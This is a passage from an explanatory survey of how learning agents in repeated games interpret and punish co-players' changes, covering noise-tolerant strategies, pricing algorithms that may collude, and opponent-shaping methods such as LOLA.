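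Finally, the observer can probe, which means changing its own behaviour to see how the co-player reacts. Suppose the small learner has exploited the observer for three rounds, and the observer then stops cooperating. Each round of mutual defection lowers the learner's estimate for defecting, from 3.6 to 3.3, 3.1 and then 2.9. Its estimate for cooperating is 3, so it now returns to cooperation. But an agent that had defected on purpose might also return after three rounds, having found that exploitation no longer works. It may be more informative to see whether the agent relapses once the observer forgives it. The learner's next exploratory defection earns 5 and tips it back into defection, typically about 20 rounds later. A strategist that expected more punishment would have little reason to relapse, although it could do so to imitate a learner.

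A probe can also change what it is meant to measure. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) studies this problem in games against programs that keep learning while they play, such as Libratus, a poker program that worked out, between sessions, new responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most. A player can find out whether a strategy works only by using it, but each use also reveals it to the opponent, so past wins can overstate the strategy's chance of winning again. The study therefore allows a player to abstain if it can't find a good enough strategy. A probe of a learning co-player has the same weakness, because the result describes the co-player as it was before it learned from the probe.

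When several agents learn at once, each one's exploration can disturb what the others observe. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2016), in *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents*, describe earlier work on this problem, which is called "exploratory action noise". Their own method avoids it by assuming a single opponent that isn't learning.

### Waiting before judging: the Derived Belief Strategy

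The Derived Belief Strategy relies on persistence. Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, designed it for a prisoner's dilemma in which random errors reverse some moves. They took the idea from a British officer's story about the trenches. After an unexpected German salvo, a German soldier climbed onto the parapet, apologised and blamed the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau argue that the apology was convincing because it fitted the German infantry's past behaviour. Their program likewise uses the other player's record to decide whether a move was an accident, in four steps:

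1. It sorts rounds by what both players did in the round before, which gives four situations. At the start it assumes that the other player follows tit-for-tat.
2. When the other player has repeatedly made the same move in one situation, the program adopts a fixed rule, such as "after mutual cooperation, it cooperates". Three repetitions are enough in Au and Nau's illustration. If a situation has no rule, the program estimates a probability and gives recent rounds more weight.
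3. If a move breaks a rule, the program suspends judgement. It counts the violation but goes on acting as if the rule still held. A later move that fits the rule resets the count to zero.
4. If the count passes a threshold, which was four in the best version, the program concludes that the other player has changed. It keeps its old rules as provisional guesses, drops them if they also fail, and learns new ones.

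In every round, the program searches ahead for the moves that would earn the most against its current model.

Au and Nau added the waiting period because a weighted average doesn't work when several accidents happen close together, which is common in a long game. If accidents reverse 10 per cent of a player's moves in a 200-round game, there is an 84 per cent chance that two moves in a row will be reversed at some point. The chance is 16 per cent for three in a row and 1.8 per cent for four.

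They entered nine versions in a 2005 competition with 10 per cent noise and 165 programs. Seven of the nine finished in the top ten, and the best came third with an average of 408.0 points per game, against the winner's 433.8. Each participant could enter up to 20 programs, and the participants behind the top two programs used most of their entries to feed points to a single "master". As a group, the winner and its helpers averaged only 379.9 points.

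The table compares the best version with two simpler rules. The percentages come from games against the 105 programs that did not belong to such teams.

| Program | Average score | Both cooperated | Cooperated while the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived Belief Strategy | 408.0 | 54% | 15% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 388.4 | 55% | 20% |
| Tit-for-tat | 388.2 | 33% | 20% |

The program kept up mutual cooperation about as often as tit-for-two-tats, but other programs exploited it less often. The gain in score was modest but worthwhile, at about 5 per cent.

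The Derived Belief Strategy suits players that follow clear rules, as many tournament programs do. When such a player breaks a rule, the move is either an error or the start of a new pattern, and a short wait usually shows which. A gradual learner gives no such signal. If its rate of cooperation after mutual cooperation has drifted from 95 to 70 per cent, the strategy would treat the drift as a long series of accidents. It revises its rule only after five violations with no cooperative move in between, which takes nearly 600 occasions on average at a defection rate of 30 per cent. A CUSUM detector needs about 14 rounds to detect the same fall when it is sudden.

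The method is also open to deliberate deception. Au and Nau describe a "hypocrite" that plays tit-for-tat most of the time but occasionally defects without provocation, and acknowledge that their program can't distinguish these defections from noise. They also doubt that any communication protocol can reliably identify accidents when the players don't completely trust each other.

In *Symbolic Noise Detection in the Noisy Iterated Chicken Game*, Au, Kraus and Nau tested whether the approach also works in two other games. In chicken, each player wants the other to give way, but both do badly if neither does. In the battle of the sexes, the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Students wrote 37 programs for each game, and the experimenters added a filter that "corrected" any move that broke an apparent rule. The filter was simpler than the original method because it judged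 each violation immediately.

In chicken, 71 per cent of the corrections fixed a real error, compared with 59 per cent in the battle of the sexes. Au and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the players changed their behaviour. The players repeated their previous pair of choices 82 per cent of the time in chicken and 72 per cent in the other game. The filter predicted 96 per cent of moves correctly in chicken and 93 per cent in the battle of the sexes, but it corrects only surprising moves, and it was wrong about those far more often. On average it changed 7 genuine moves per game in chicken and 11 in the battle of the sexes.

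### Testing whether a change follows a cooperative learning rule

The Derived Belief Strategy compares a co-player's moves with a fixed rule. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) proposed comparing them with a learning rule instead. Its agent, L-TFT ("learning tit-for-tat"), is designed for a co-player whose policy changes. It treats the co-player as cooperative if the changes look like steps towards a higher combined payoff. The wider aim was to find a pair of learning algorithms that neither agent's owner would want to replace.

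L-TFT fits two sequences of policies to the co-player's recent moves. The first is unconstrained, so each policy is the one that best predicts the moves in its block of play. The second must follow the cooperative learning rule, so each policy is the previous one after an update that raises the total payoff. If the co-player is learning to cooperate, the second sequence should predict its moves about as well as the first. Even then, the unconstrained sequence has an advantage because it can also fit chance patterns in the moves.

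The agent then uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the same data, to check whether the difference could be due to chance. It draws 20 moves at random from the last 200, with replacement, calculates how much more probable they are under one sequence than under the other, and repeats this 50 times. If the unconstrained sequence predicts better in at least about 95 per cent of the samples, the agent rejects the hypothesis of cooperation and punishes the co-player. For stability, it bases the decision on an average over the last 20 steps.

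A simplified case shows how tolerant this test is. Suppose the cooperative rule predicts that the co-player now cooperates 80 per cent of the time, but the co-player has cooperated in only 60 per cent of its recent moves. About one sample in eight still favours the cooperative rule, so the agent does not punish. If the co-player has cooperated in only 40 per cent of those moves, about one sample in fifty favours the rule, and the agent punishes.

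In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, the agent knew the learning rate, or how large the co-player's updates were. Two L-TFT agents learned to cooperate with each other. When L-TFT played a naive learner, which adjusts its policy to raise only its own payoff, it detected the difference and punished the learner for one episode at a time. The two ended in mutual defection. Clifton and Riché conclude that the test can distinguish a cooperative learner from a naive one. However, a naive learner's defections come from learning drift, and L-TFT punishes them just as it would a deliberate switch. It tests whether a co-player follows one particular learning rule and treats any other cause of change as defection.

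The Coin Game is a harder test, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins of both colours. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Two L-TFT agents learned to take only coins of their own colour, but two agents trained with PPO did not. When L-TFT played against a PPO learner, its punishment pushed the learner's payoff below what a PPO learner earns against another PPO learner. Punishing also left L-TFT with a very low payoff.

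An observer will rarely know its co-player's learning rate. In a further prisoner's dilemma experiment, the agent estimated the rate along with the policies, using a search that kept a pool of guesses and repeatedly discarded poor ones. The agent still knew the form of the learning rule and the co-player's payoffs. Estimating the rate makes the test more realistic, but it also makes the cooperative explanation easier to fit to the moves, as with the unknown step size above.

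Clifton and Riché say they needed a fair amount of tuning to get the results they wanted. The test became unstable when the fitted policies were nearly certain about the co-player's next move. The test adds up logarithms of probabilities, so when the co-player makes a move that a policy gave a probability of 0.001, it counts more than four times as heavily as a move given a probability of 0.2. Clifton and Riché therefore kept the policies fairly random at the start of training.

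The test also has a more basic weakness, which appeared in the Coin Game. There are often several equally short routes to a coin. If the agent's model predicts that a cooperative co-player will go left and then up, but the co-player goes up and then left, the test counts the unexpected moves as evidence of defection, even though the co-player took only its own coin and harmed nobody. Clifton and Riché avoided this by rewarding policies for keeping their probabilities spread out, so that the model would not predict only one route. That works in a small grid, where the alternatives are few and easy to find, but in a more complicated task a co-player could cooperate in a way that the model does not cover.

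### When people can see what their partners intended

All these methods infer intentions from moves. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested what people do when they can see their partner's intentions. They used the noisy prisoner's dilemma from their earlier experiment, but after each round players also saw which move their partner had chosen, even if the computer had reversed it. The table shows how often people cooperated in the last four games of a session.

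| Benefit of cooperating, relative to its cost | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

When players could see their partners' intentions, cooperation returned to roughly the level reached without errors. When a partner's intention and move differed, 82 per cent of players' next choices matched the intention. Players also used simpler strategies. With hidden intentions, 43 per cent of the cooperative strategies depended on at most the previous round, compared with 74 per cent at the lower benefit and 81 per cent at the higher one when intentions were visible. Rand and colleagues infer that people had needed the longer memory partly to work out what their partners meant.

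Making intentions visible also changed which strategies did well. At the lower benefit, constant defection earned the most when intentions were hidden. When they were visible, it earned an estimated 4.1 units per game, compared with 5.5 for a version of tit-for-tat that responded to intentions and ignored accidents.

Some people still reacted to outcomes. At the lower benefit, about 15 per cent were punitive, counting accidental defections against a partner but giving no credit for accidental cooperation. At the higher benefit, about 19 per cent were tolerant, retaliating only if the partner both meant to defect and did. In a follow-up with 96 people recruited online, participants judged a bad outcome less intentional when the instructions called it an error than when they described it as the result of a lottery.

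This is good evidence that information about intentions can prevent needless retaliation, at least when the information is reliable, as it was here because the computer supplied it. Like contrition, such information would help most with exploration noise, because a learner could disclose which of its moves were random. It would help less with drift, because a drifting learner would choose "defect" every time, just as a traitor would. To tell the two apart, the observer would need to know how the learner came to prefer defection.

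### Judging the harm instead of the cause

An agent can also punish a co-player according to the harm done, without working out why the co-player acted that way. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, train a neural network to predict which of a co-player's actions would hurt the agent most in each situation. The network gives every possible action a probability, which is higher for more harmful actions. An action counts as a defection if its probability is above the average for all the available actions, which is 0.2 when there are five.

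The agent trains this predictor first, then freezes it while learning its own policy, so that the standard for defection stays constant. If the predictor kept learning too, the agent might punish a co-player for an action it had previously left unpunished, and the co-player would have difficulty learning what to avoid.

The agent punishes more harmful actions more severely. In a game where players contribute to a shared fund, those who gave nothing received the full penalty, while those who gave a little received 70 or 79 per cent of it. If punishment doesn't reduce a co-player's defections, the agent punishes that player less often, because punishing lowers its own payoff.

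Agents using this method learned to cooperate in four small games. In the Coin Game, they reached a collective reward of 24.6, compared with 0.01 when the experimenters replaced the trained predictor with a random one. Removing the adjustment for ineffective punishment made almost no difference when the agents played each other, because they soon stopped defecting. But without the adjustment, an agent kept punishing co-players that followed a fixed rule of defection, even though the punishment had no effect. Tang and colleagues note that they tested the method only in relatively simple environments.

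By design, the predictor classifies an exploratory move, a drifting policy and a deliberate switch to defection the same way if they do the same harm. In the stag-hunt game, it counts hunting a hare as defection even if the hunter is only being cautious. The record of whether punishment works adds some information, much as a probe would, by separating co-players that change under punishment from those that don't. But a naive learner and a calculating exploiter may both change.

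## Do pricing algorithms punish each other's experiments?

The agents in the previous section retaliated because their designers had programmed them to. Economists have also studied pricing programs that were not designed to retaliate. They let pairs of these programs compete for hundreds of thousands of rounds, each pursuing only its own profit. Each program tries random prices to gather information, and its rival detects these experiments as sudden price changes. If the programs learn to answer price cuts with price cuts, they may punish each other's experiments.

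### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

The best-known market of this kind comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In every round, each firm picks one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 without knowing the other's choice. If both charge the competitive price, about 1.47, neither can gain in that round by changing its own price. Their joint profit is highest when both charge the monopoly price, about 1.92.

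In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) analysed a version with only those two prices, which turns the market into a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the profits for one round, with the firm's profit listed first.

| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.92 | 0.338, 0.338 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| Firm charges 1.47 | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

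Each firm's program uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate for every price in every situation. A situation here is the pair of prices from the last round, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. Each estimate stands for the firm's total future profit if it charges that price now and the best-looking prices afterwards, with each later round counting 5 per cent less than the one before. After every round the program updates one estimate:

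new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation).

The last term lets the program connect a price cut with its consequences. When a grim co-player punished the small learner from the first section, the learner rated cooperation lower because it was cooperating when it was punished. A Q-learner can instead assign a low value to the price war and rate the cut that led to it lower. In the two-price market, undercutting for one round gains 0.030, while one round with both firms charging 1.47 costs each of them 0.115. One round of punishment is therefore enough to make the cut a poor choice.

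At first, both programs choose every price at random. The chance of a random price falls to 67 per cent after 100,000 rounds, 37 per cent after 250,000 and 2 per cent after a million. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and ended each one when neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds. By then, the average profit was 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Programs that had no memory of past prices, or that gave little weight to future profits, ended up much closer to the competitive level, as one would expect if the high prices depend on a threat.

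### The forced price cut

To look for the threat of punishment, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round after learning had ended. The other program cut its own price in the next round. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable for the firm that made it in more than 95 per cent of cases, typically lowering its discounted profits by 3 or 4 per cent.

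The size of the cut made little difference to the response. When both firms had been charging 1.78, the rival's next price was about 1.54 whether the forced cut was to 1.43 or only to 1.74. The firm that had made the cut also moved to about 1.54, so after a small cut it lowered its price again. Calvano and colleagues suggest that it was anticipating the punishment, since its rival's price was still high when it chose. The further cut could also be what Courthoud (2021) calls self-punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* showed that programs can learn to lower their prices after their own cuts even when their strategies ignore the rival completely.

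None of the 15-price programs learned to punish forever. Calvano and colleagues explain that one program would eventually cut its price as an experiment, and both would then stay in the price war until they happened to experiment their way out together. In the two-price market, suppose both programs play grim and each picks a price at random in a tenth of rounds. They keep the high price for about 10 rounds at a time, then return to it only when both pick it at random in the same round, which takes about 400 rounds on average. Two win-stay, lose-shift players would be back at the high price two rounds after the experiment. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) found that the most successful Q-learners in its simpler market had learned that strategy.

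The explanation is plausible, but Calvano and colleagues inferred it from the strategies that survived. It also requires experiments to be common while those strategies form. In the two-price simulations of den Boer and colleagues, 2.4 per cent of pairs finished with both programs playing grim, so fading exploration makes permanent punishment rare but doesn't rule it out.

### What happened to the experiments during training?

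Forcing a price cut after training shows how the finished programs would respond to an experiment, but not how they responded to each other's experiments while they were learning. Direct evidence would be a count, taken during training, of how often one program's random price cut led the other to cut its price too. The available measurements come close to this, but none of them is that count.

Early in training, programs have little to punish, because half of a program's random choices fall in the first 173,000 rounds, when its rival is also choosing mostly at random. Den Boer and colleagues proved that if programs explore often enough, the only equilibrium is for both to charge one fixed price regardless of the last round. In the two-price market, grim becomes an equilibrium only when the chance of a random choice falls below 52 per cent, and win-stay, lose-shift only when it falls below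 29 per cent.

The simulations by den Boer and colleagues followed this timetable. Exploration faded faster than in the original market, falling to 29 per cent by round 12,308. Before then, hardly any pairs played win-stay, lose-shift. By about round 40,000, when exploration was down to 2 per cent, 41 per cent of pairs had started to converge on it. Each program still made some 2,700 random choices between those two rounds. A win-stay, lose-shift player charges the low price after any round in which the two prices differed, so once a pair had learned the strategy, an experiment that broke the pattern would normally have set off a round of low prices. This is good indirect evidence that programs punish experiments late in training, but the researchers tracked the programs' strategies and did not count the price wars that experiments caused.

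The total amount of punishment depends on when high prices appear. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that in its Q-learning runs they appeared late and abruptly, probably once exploration had fallen low enough. But Calvano and colleagues saw profits begin to rise long before learning ended. If high prices typically appear late, most experiments happen before there is any cooperation to disturb.

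Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested programs partway through training. The programs used soft actor-critic, a method in which neural networks choose from a continuous range of prices and learn how much to randomise in each situation. At several points in each of 100 runs, Frick copied the current strategies into a separate test, switched off the randomness, and forced one program to undercut its rival for one round.

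| Rounds of training | Share of forced cuts that were unprofitable | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41% | 35–49% |
| 20,000 | 32% | 26–39% |
| 30,000 | 29% | 23–36% |
| 40,000 | 31% | 24–38% |
| 50,000 | 36% | 30–43% |

The first figure is not evidence of early punishment, because prices were still near the competitive level after 10,000 rounds and there was little to gain by undercutting. The rise from 29 to 36 per cent could be chance, since the intervals overlap. Still, some pairs clearly had strategies that would make a price cut unprofitable while they were still learning and randomising. In most other cases there was little to gain from a cut, typically only hundredths of a per cent when it was profitable.

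Another experiment shows that what looks like retaliation can have a different cause. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) trained language-model pricing agents against a scripted rival that charged the monopoly price but, from the third round on, cut its price at random in half of all rounds. An agent could stop these cuts for ten rounds by answering with a price well below both the competitive price and the rival's cut. The agents started such a price war in at most 1 per cent of their answers. Instead, they copied the rival's lower price. Someone watching only the prices would see a cut followed by a matching cut and might call it punishment. But copying was immediately profitable, and it did not deter the rival, which went on cutting its price about seven times per episode.

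### Price wars after bad luck

In the market above, each program sees exactly what its rival charged. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that can confuse a rival's move with a random change in demand. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the market price is a demand level, either 290 or 310 with equal probability, minus total output. The programs see only the last price, not each other's output or the demand level. The competitive output is 100 per firm, and joint profit is highest when each firm produces 75.

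Suppose each firm produces 75. The price is 160 if demand is high and 140 if it is low. If demand is high but one firm secretly produces 95, the price is also 140. A program that responds to a price of 140 must therefore respond in the same way to low demand and to cheating.

On average, the programs learned to produce more when the last price was lower, so a fall in demand set off a price war just as a rival's expansion did. The programs kept no record of when a war had begun, but the wars still faded. Each response was mild enough for the price to recover a little, and the higher price led to a milder response in the next round. The firms' profits ended up about 76 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, compared with 84 per cent when demand was constant and outputs were visible. Calzolari and colleagues attribute about 9 percentage points of lost profit to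 the imperfect monitoring itself.

They also give the standard argument, from the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter, for why punishing bad luck can be necessary. If firms excused every price fall that weak demand might explain, a firm could cheat and blame demand. To deter cheating, fully rational players would start some price wars even knowing that probably nobody had cheated. In such a market, a price war after bad luck doesn't mean that a firm has misjudged its rival.

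When demand varied more, from 250 to 350, the programs became more tolerant. Their output hardly changed across the higher prices and rose only after large price falls. This resembles the lenient strategies people used in the noisy prisoner's dilemma. Calzolari and colleagues note that a program's own exploration could trigger punishment just as a demand shock could, but their test again forced a deviation after learning had ended.

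### Is the response a punishment at all?

Economists call high prices collusion only when a scheme of rewards and punishments makes undercutting unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues read the forced-cut test as evidence of such a scheme, but much of the later literature disputes that reading.

One way to test whether price wars are punishment is to force one program to raise its price. A price rise sends customers to the rival, so the rival has nothing to punish. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off aggressive price wars. Programs sometimes even settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punished departures from them.

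Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested 1,024 pairs of Q-learners trained in the 15-price market. They first reproduced the original result. When they forced one firm to cut its price, the rival lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. When they instead forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival still lowered its price in 960 pairs, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices recovered in the same way as after a cut.

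The audit also followed each pair from all 225 possible situations. In 914 pairs, every starting point led back to the same price or cycle of prices. Calvano and colleagues had reported almost the same figure, 92 per cent of sessions, as a sign that their programs reliably restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude instead that if a pair ends up at the same prices from every starting point, its return after a price cut shows nothing about why it returns. Pairs with random numbers in their tables also returned 70 per cent of the time, though they took an average of 14 rounds instead of 5.

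Neither finding settles whether the programs deter price cuts. A pair of win-stay, lose-shift players also returns to cooperation from every starting point, yet den Boer and colleagues count that pair as a collusive equilibrium, because each firm would lose by undercutting. A rule that punishes every departure from the usual price, upwards or downwards, can still deter cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule need not respond only to cuts. The price-rise test shows that the programs don't single out harmful changes, but it doesn't show whether they deter them.

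#### Does undercutting pay?

Den Boer and colleagues constructed a pair of two-price strategies that pass the forced-cut test without being an equilibrium. Each firm charges the low price only if firm 1 alone charged it in the last round. If firm 1 is forced to cut its price, both firms charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high price. The cut leaves firm 1 worse off, as in the original experiment. But firm 1 never responds to a cut by firm 2, so firm 2 could undercut it in every round and earn 9 per cent more. Forcing each firm to cut in turn would expose this pair, but a similar weakness could be much harder to find with 15 prices and strategies that cover 225 situations.

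The audit looked for such weaknesses by calculating each program's best possible plan against its partner's final strategy. On average, the best plan would have raised discounted profits by 17.5 per cent. Both programs were already doing as well as they could in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The learned response deters a single price cut followed by a return to normal, which usually loses money. By this measure, though, it does not deter a firm that plans ahead for its rival's response, because such a firm can do better by departing from its usual prices for longer.

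This is the strongest evidence against the punishment reading, but it has two limitations. First, most of the audited pairs trained for a fixed two million rounds instead of following the original stopping rule. When the auditors retrained five pairs with that rule, the average gain fell to 10.4 per cent, and five pairs are too few to show how common such weaknesses are in fully trained programs. Second, the calculation assumes that the partner's strategy stays fixed. That is reasonable if the partner's owner has switched learning off, but a partner that kept learning might change its response before the plan produced its gain.

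#### High prices without a threat

If undercutting would be profitable, something other than a threat must keep prices high. The simplest possible explanation is that the programs never learn that undercutting is profitable. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) proved that, in their model, Q-learners that start with all estimates at zero have a positive chance of settling on a high price for this reason. The same mechanism can leave them stuck at the competitive price. The proof relies on both firms charging the same price in every round of experimentation, which is very unlikely if that phase is long, so it shows that the outcome is possible but not how often it occurs.

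Banchio and Mantegazza (2023) described another mechanism, called spontaneous coupling. As Chica and colleagues summarise it, when two learners rarely explore, the errors in their estimates persist and move together. If both charge a low price and earn little, both lower their estimates of what that price earns. They may then switch to the high price at about the same time, find that it is profitable, and stay there for a while. This can happen even when neither learner remembers what the other did, and so neither could be punishing the other.

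Calvano and colleagues dispute the view that nothing is being punished. In their 2020 work, they found that after a small price cut, both firms went lower than the cut itself. A system that was merely returning to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first. They also found that learning settings with harsher responses produced higher profits. In 2023, they distinguished genuine collusion, which a reward-punishment scheme sustains, from spurious collusion, in which programs fail to discover that undercutting is profitable. They classed the results of their 2020 method as genuine collusion because of the response to forced cuts and because high prices depended on how much the programs valued the future.

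The dependence on future profits is the best of these arguments, since coupling between programs with no memory wouldn't obviously produce it. The extra drop after a small cut is weaker evidence, because a price rise produces a similar drop. The link between harsh responses and high profits may be partly mechanical, because a high price has further to fall.

In Frick's study, learned punishments made a one-round price cut unprofitable in 36 per cent of the tested cases at the end of training, and 83 per cent of those cuts stayed unprofitable when the firm repeated them for five rounds. So some programs learn responses that deter simple cheating, but many charge high prices without any. The audit calculated the best long-run plan against each program, but Frick did not, so some of the pairs that seemed secure might have failed that test.

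One of Frick's pairs also shows how a learned response can turn a single incident into lasting conflict. Its prices returned to their high level after a small forced change, but settled near the competitive price after a larger one. An experiment of the wrong size could have ended cooperation in that pair, at least until further experiments or learning restored it.

### What happens when the programs meet a stranger?

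Swapping partners tests whether a program has learned a general rule or has only adapted to one partner. Calvano and colleagues swapped their trained programs between pairs, switched off exploration and let learning continue. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then regained much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. In the market with hidden outputs, it fell from 75 to about 40 per cent before recovering.

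The audit did the same with learning switched off, so the programs could not adapt to their new partners. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the original pairs averaged 0.669. In 2,000 pairings of strangers, the average was 0.134, a fall of 80 per cent. It was just as low when both programs had settled on the same price with their old partners, because they had learned incompatible ways of returning to it.

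A program trained with one partner learns one pattern of prices well. For other situations, the values in its table are left over from early exploration, so it may respond to an unfamiliar program's ordinary price by cutting its own. The other program may then cut its price too, even though neither has tried to exploit the other. Training against many partners is one possible remedy. People are even harder to fit into a learned pattern. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* found that outcomes varied greatly when its trained programs faced human sellers, because people chose very different strategies.

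Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired their programs with a grim player that would keep the high price for as long as they did. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the programs undercut it and triggered permanent punishment. The programs' tables were large enough to hold a better response, since the auditors wrote both forgiving and grim rules into tables of the same size. The programs hadn't learned one because training with a single partner didn't reward it.

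### The same response to every cause

Whichever side is right about punishment, each Q-learner in the 15-price market has no information about its rival except the last price. If the rival's price drops from 1.78 to 1.58, the program looks up the same entry in its table whether the drop was an experiment, a step in gradual learning or the start of a planned exploitation, so it can't respond differently to each. The price-rise tests show that the learned response often fails to separate even a helpful change from a harmful one.

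It is therefore a mistake to infer the rival's motives from the price war. A human manager who saw the rival's price fall to 1.54 after an experiment might conclude that the rival had taken offence, and a model that assumed a fixed strategy might record the drop as a defection. Both would be adding a motive that the rival's table doesn't contain. The response can still do as much damage as retaliation, because profits fall just as far and the other program learns from the loss.

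Better information might change what the programs learn, but it would not necessarily help them interpret each other. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) varied whether firms updated their prices at the same time. When programs responded to the rival's current price, reward-punishment patterns survived fairly well even if firms updated at different times. When programs responded to the rival's average price since their own last update, the patterns were much more fragile. The study concludes that regulators should pay attention to the kind of information pricing programs receive.

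Regulators would want to weaken the firms' cooperation because it comes at customers' expense. The audited pairs charged about 1.78 on average, a fifth more than the competitive price of 1.47, so a price war that begins with a misread experiment saves buyers money for as long as it lasts. In most of the examples so far, by contrast, a misreading that ends cooperation hurts everyone involved.

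## What changes when an agent models its co-players as learners?

The pricing programs in the last section responded to a rival's latest price without estimating how the rival was learning. An agent can instead use a learner model, which predicts a co-player's next policy from its current policy and a rule for how experience changes that policy. Most of the models described so far treat the co-player's policy as fixed and use it to predict the next action.

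A model of this kind produced the earlier prediction that the small learner would start defecting straight after its seventh experiment. Such a model can also predict how the learner would respond if the co-player changed its behaviour.

In *Learning from induced changes in opponent (re)actions in multi-agent games* (2005), 't Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré presented an algorithm that estimates from experience how an opponent's policy shifts after the agent's own actions, then looks ahead for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward. They argued that an agent that models only the opponent's current policy sees a cooperative opponent as a chance to gain by defecting, and overlooks that the opponent will then learn to defect too. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two copies of their algorithm learned a form of tit-for-tat. Researchers now use the term "opponent shaping" for choosing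 behaviour partly for its effect on how a co-player learns.

### Looking one learning step ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known shaping method, LOLA. A LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is a naive learner, which treats all other agents as a fixed part of the environment.

Suppose a single number θ₁ sets the agent's policy and θ₂ sets the co-player's. Their average payoffs, V₁ and V₂, depend on both numbers. A naive co-player changes θ₂ in whichever direction raises V₂, by

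Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂,

where η is its step size and ∂V₂/∂θ₂ is the rate at which V₂ rises as θ₂ rises. A naive agent would adjust θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its payoff against the co-player's present policy. A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after the co-player's next learning step. If that step is small, this is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

To find out which way to move θ₁, the agent differentiates this expression with respect to θ₁. The co-player's step Δθ₂ also depends on θ₁, so the result has three terms:

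∂V₁/∂θ₁ + Δθ₂ × ∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

The first term is the naive learner's own update. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) calls the second term "anticipate" and the third "shape". Anticipating means adjusting to the policy the co-player is moving toward. The shaping term multiplies two quantities: how much the agent would gain if θ₂ rose, and how much a change in θ₁ would strengthen the co-player's incentive to raise θ₂. The original LOLA kept the naive and shaping terms but left out anticipation. Real policies have many parameters, so each product becomes a sum over them.

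### Why shaping can produce tit-for-tat

The shaping term is easiest to follow in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability c after its co-player has cooperated and with probability d after its co-player has defected. The co-player cooperates with probability q regardless of earlier moves. All three probabilities start at one half.

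A naive agent takes q as given. Cooperating then only lowers its payoff, whose derivative with respect to each of c and d is −0.75, so the agent reduces both. The naive co-player is also drifting towards defection, since the derivative of its payoff with respect to q is −1.5.

The agent can weaken that drift. If it raises c by 0.1, the co-player's derivative goes from −1.5 to −1.2, and if it lowers d by 0.1, the derivative goes to −1.1. Either change makes the agent's cooperation depend more on the co-player's. The agent would gain 3.5 points per unit increase in q, so the shaping term is 3.5 × 3 × η = 10.5η for c and 3.5 × (−4) × η = −14η for d. With the naive terms added, the agent moves c and d in proportion to

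−0.75 + 10.5η for c, and −0.75 − 14η for d.

If η is above about 0.07, the agent becomes more likely to cooperate after cooperation and less likely to after defection. Repeated updates of this kind move it towards tit-for-tat, against which a co-player that learns from its long-run payoff raises q. If η is smaller, the agent expects to influence its co-player too little to make cooperation worthwhile, so it lowers both probabilities. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) found the same dependence in simulations. When the agents assumed a low learning rate, every method tested ended in mutual defection.

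In the original experiments, each agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each agent received −1 per round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected, while a lone defector received 0 and its victim −3. Over 50 runs, Foerster and colleagues reported that pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time and averaged −1.06 per round, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. When the LOLA agents had to estimate the derivatives from sampled games, tit-for-tat play fell to 66 per cent and their average payoff to −1.17.

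Influencing a co-player's learning matters more than predicting it. In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) tested LookAhead, an older method that predicts the co-player's next learning step but does not try to influence it. LookAhead agents mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma, so predicting how a co-player will learn is not enough to prevent mutual defection.

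### When both players try to shape each other

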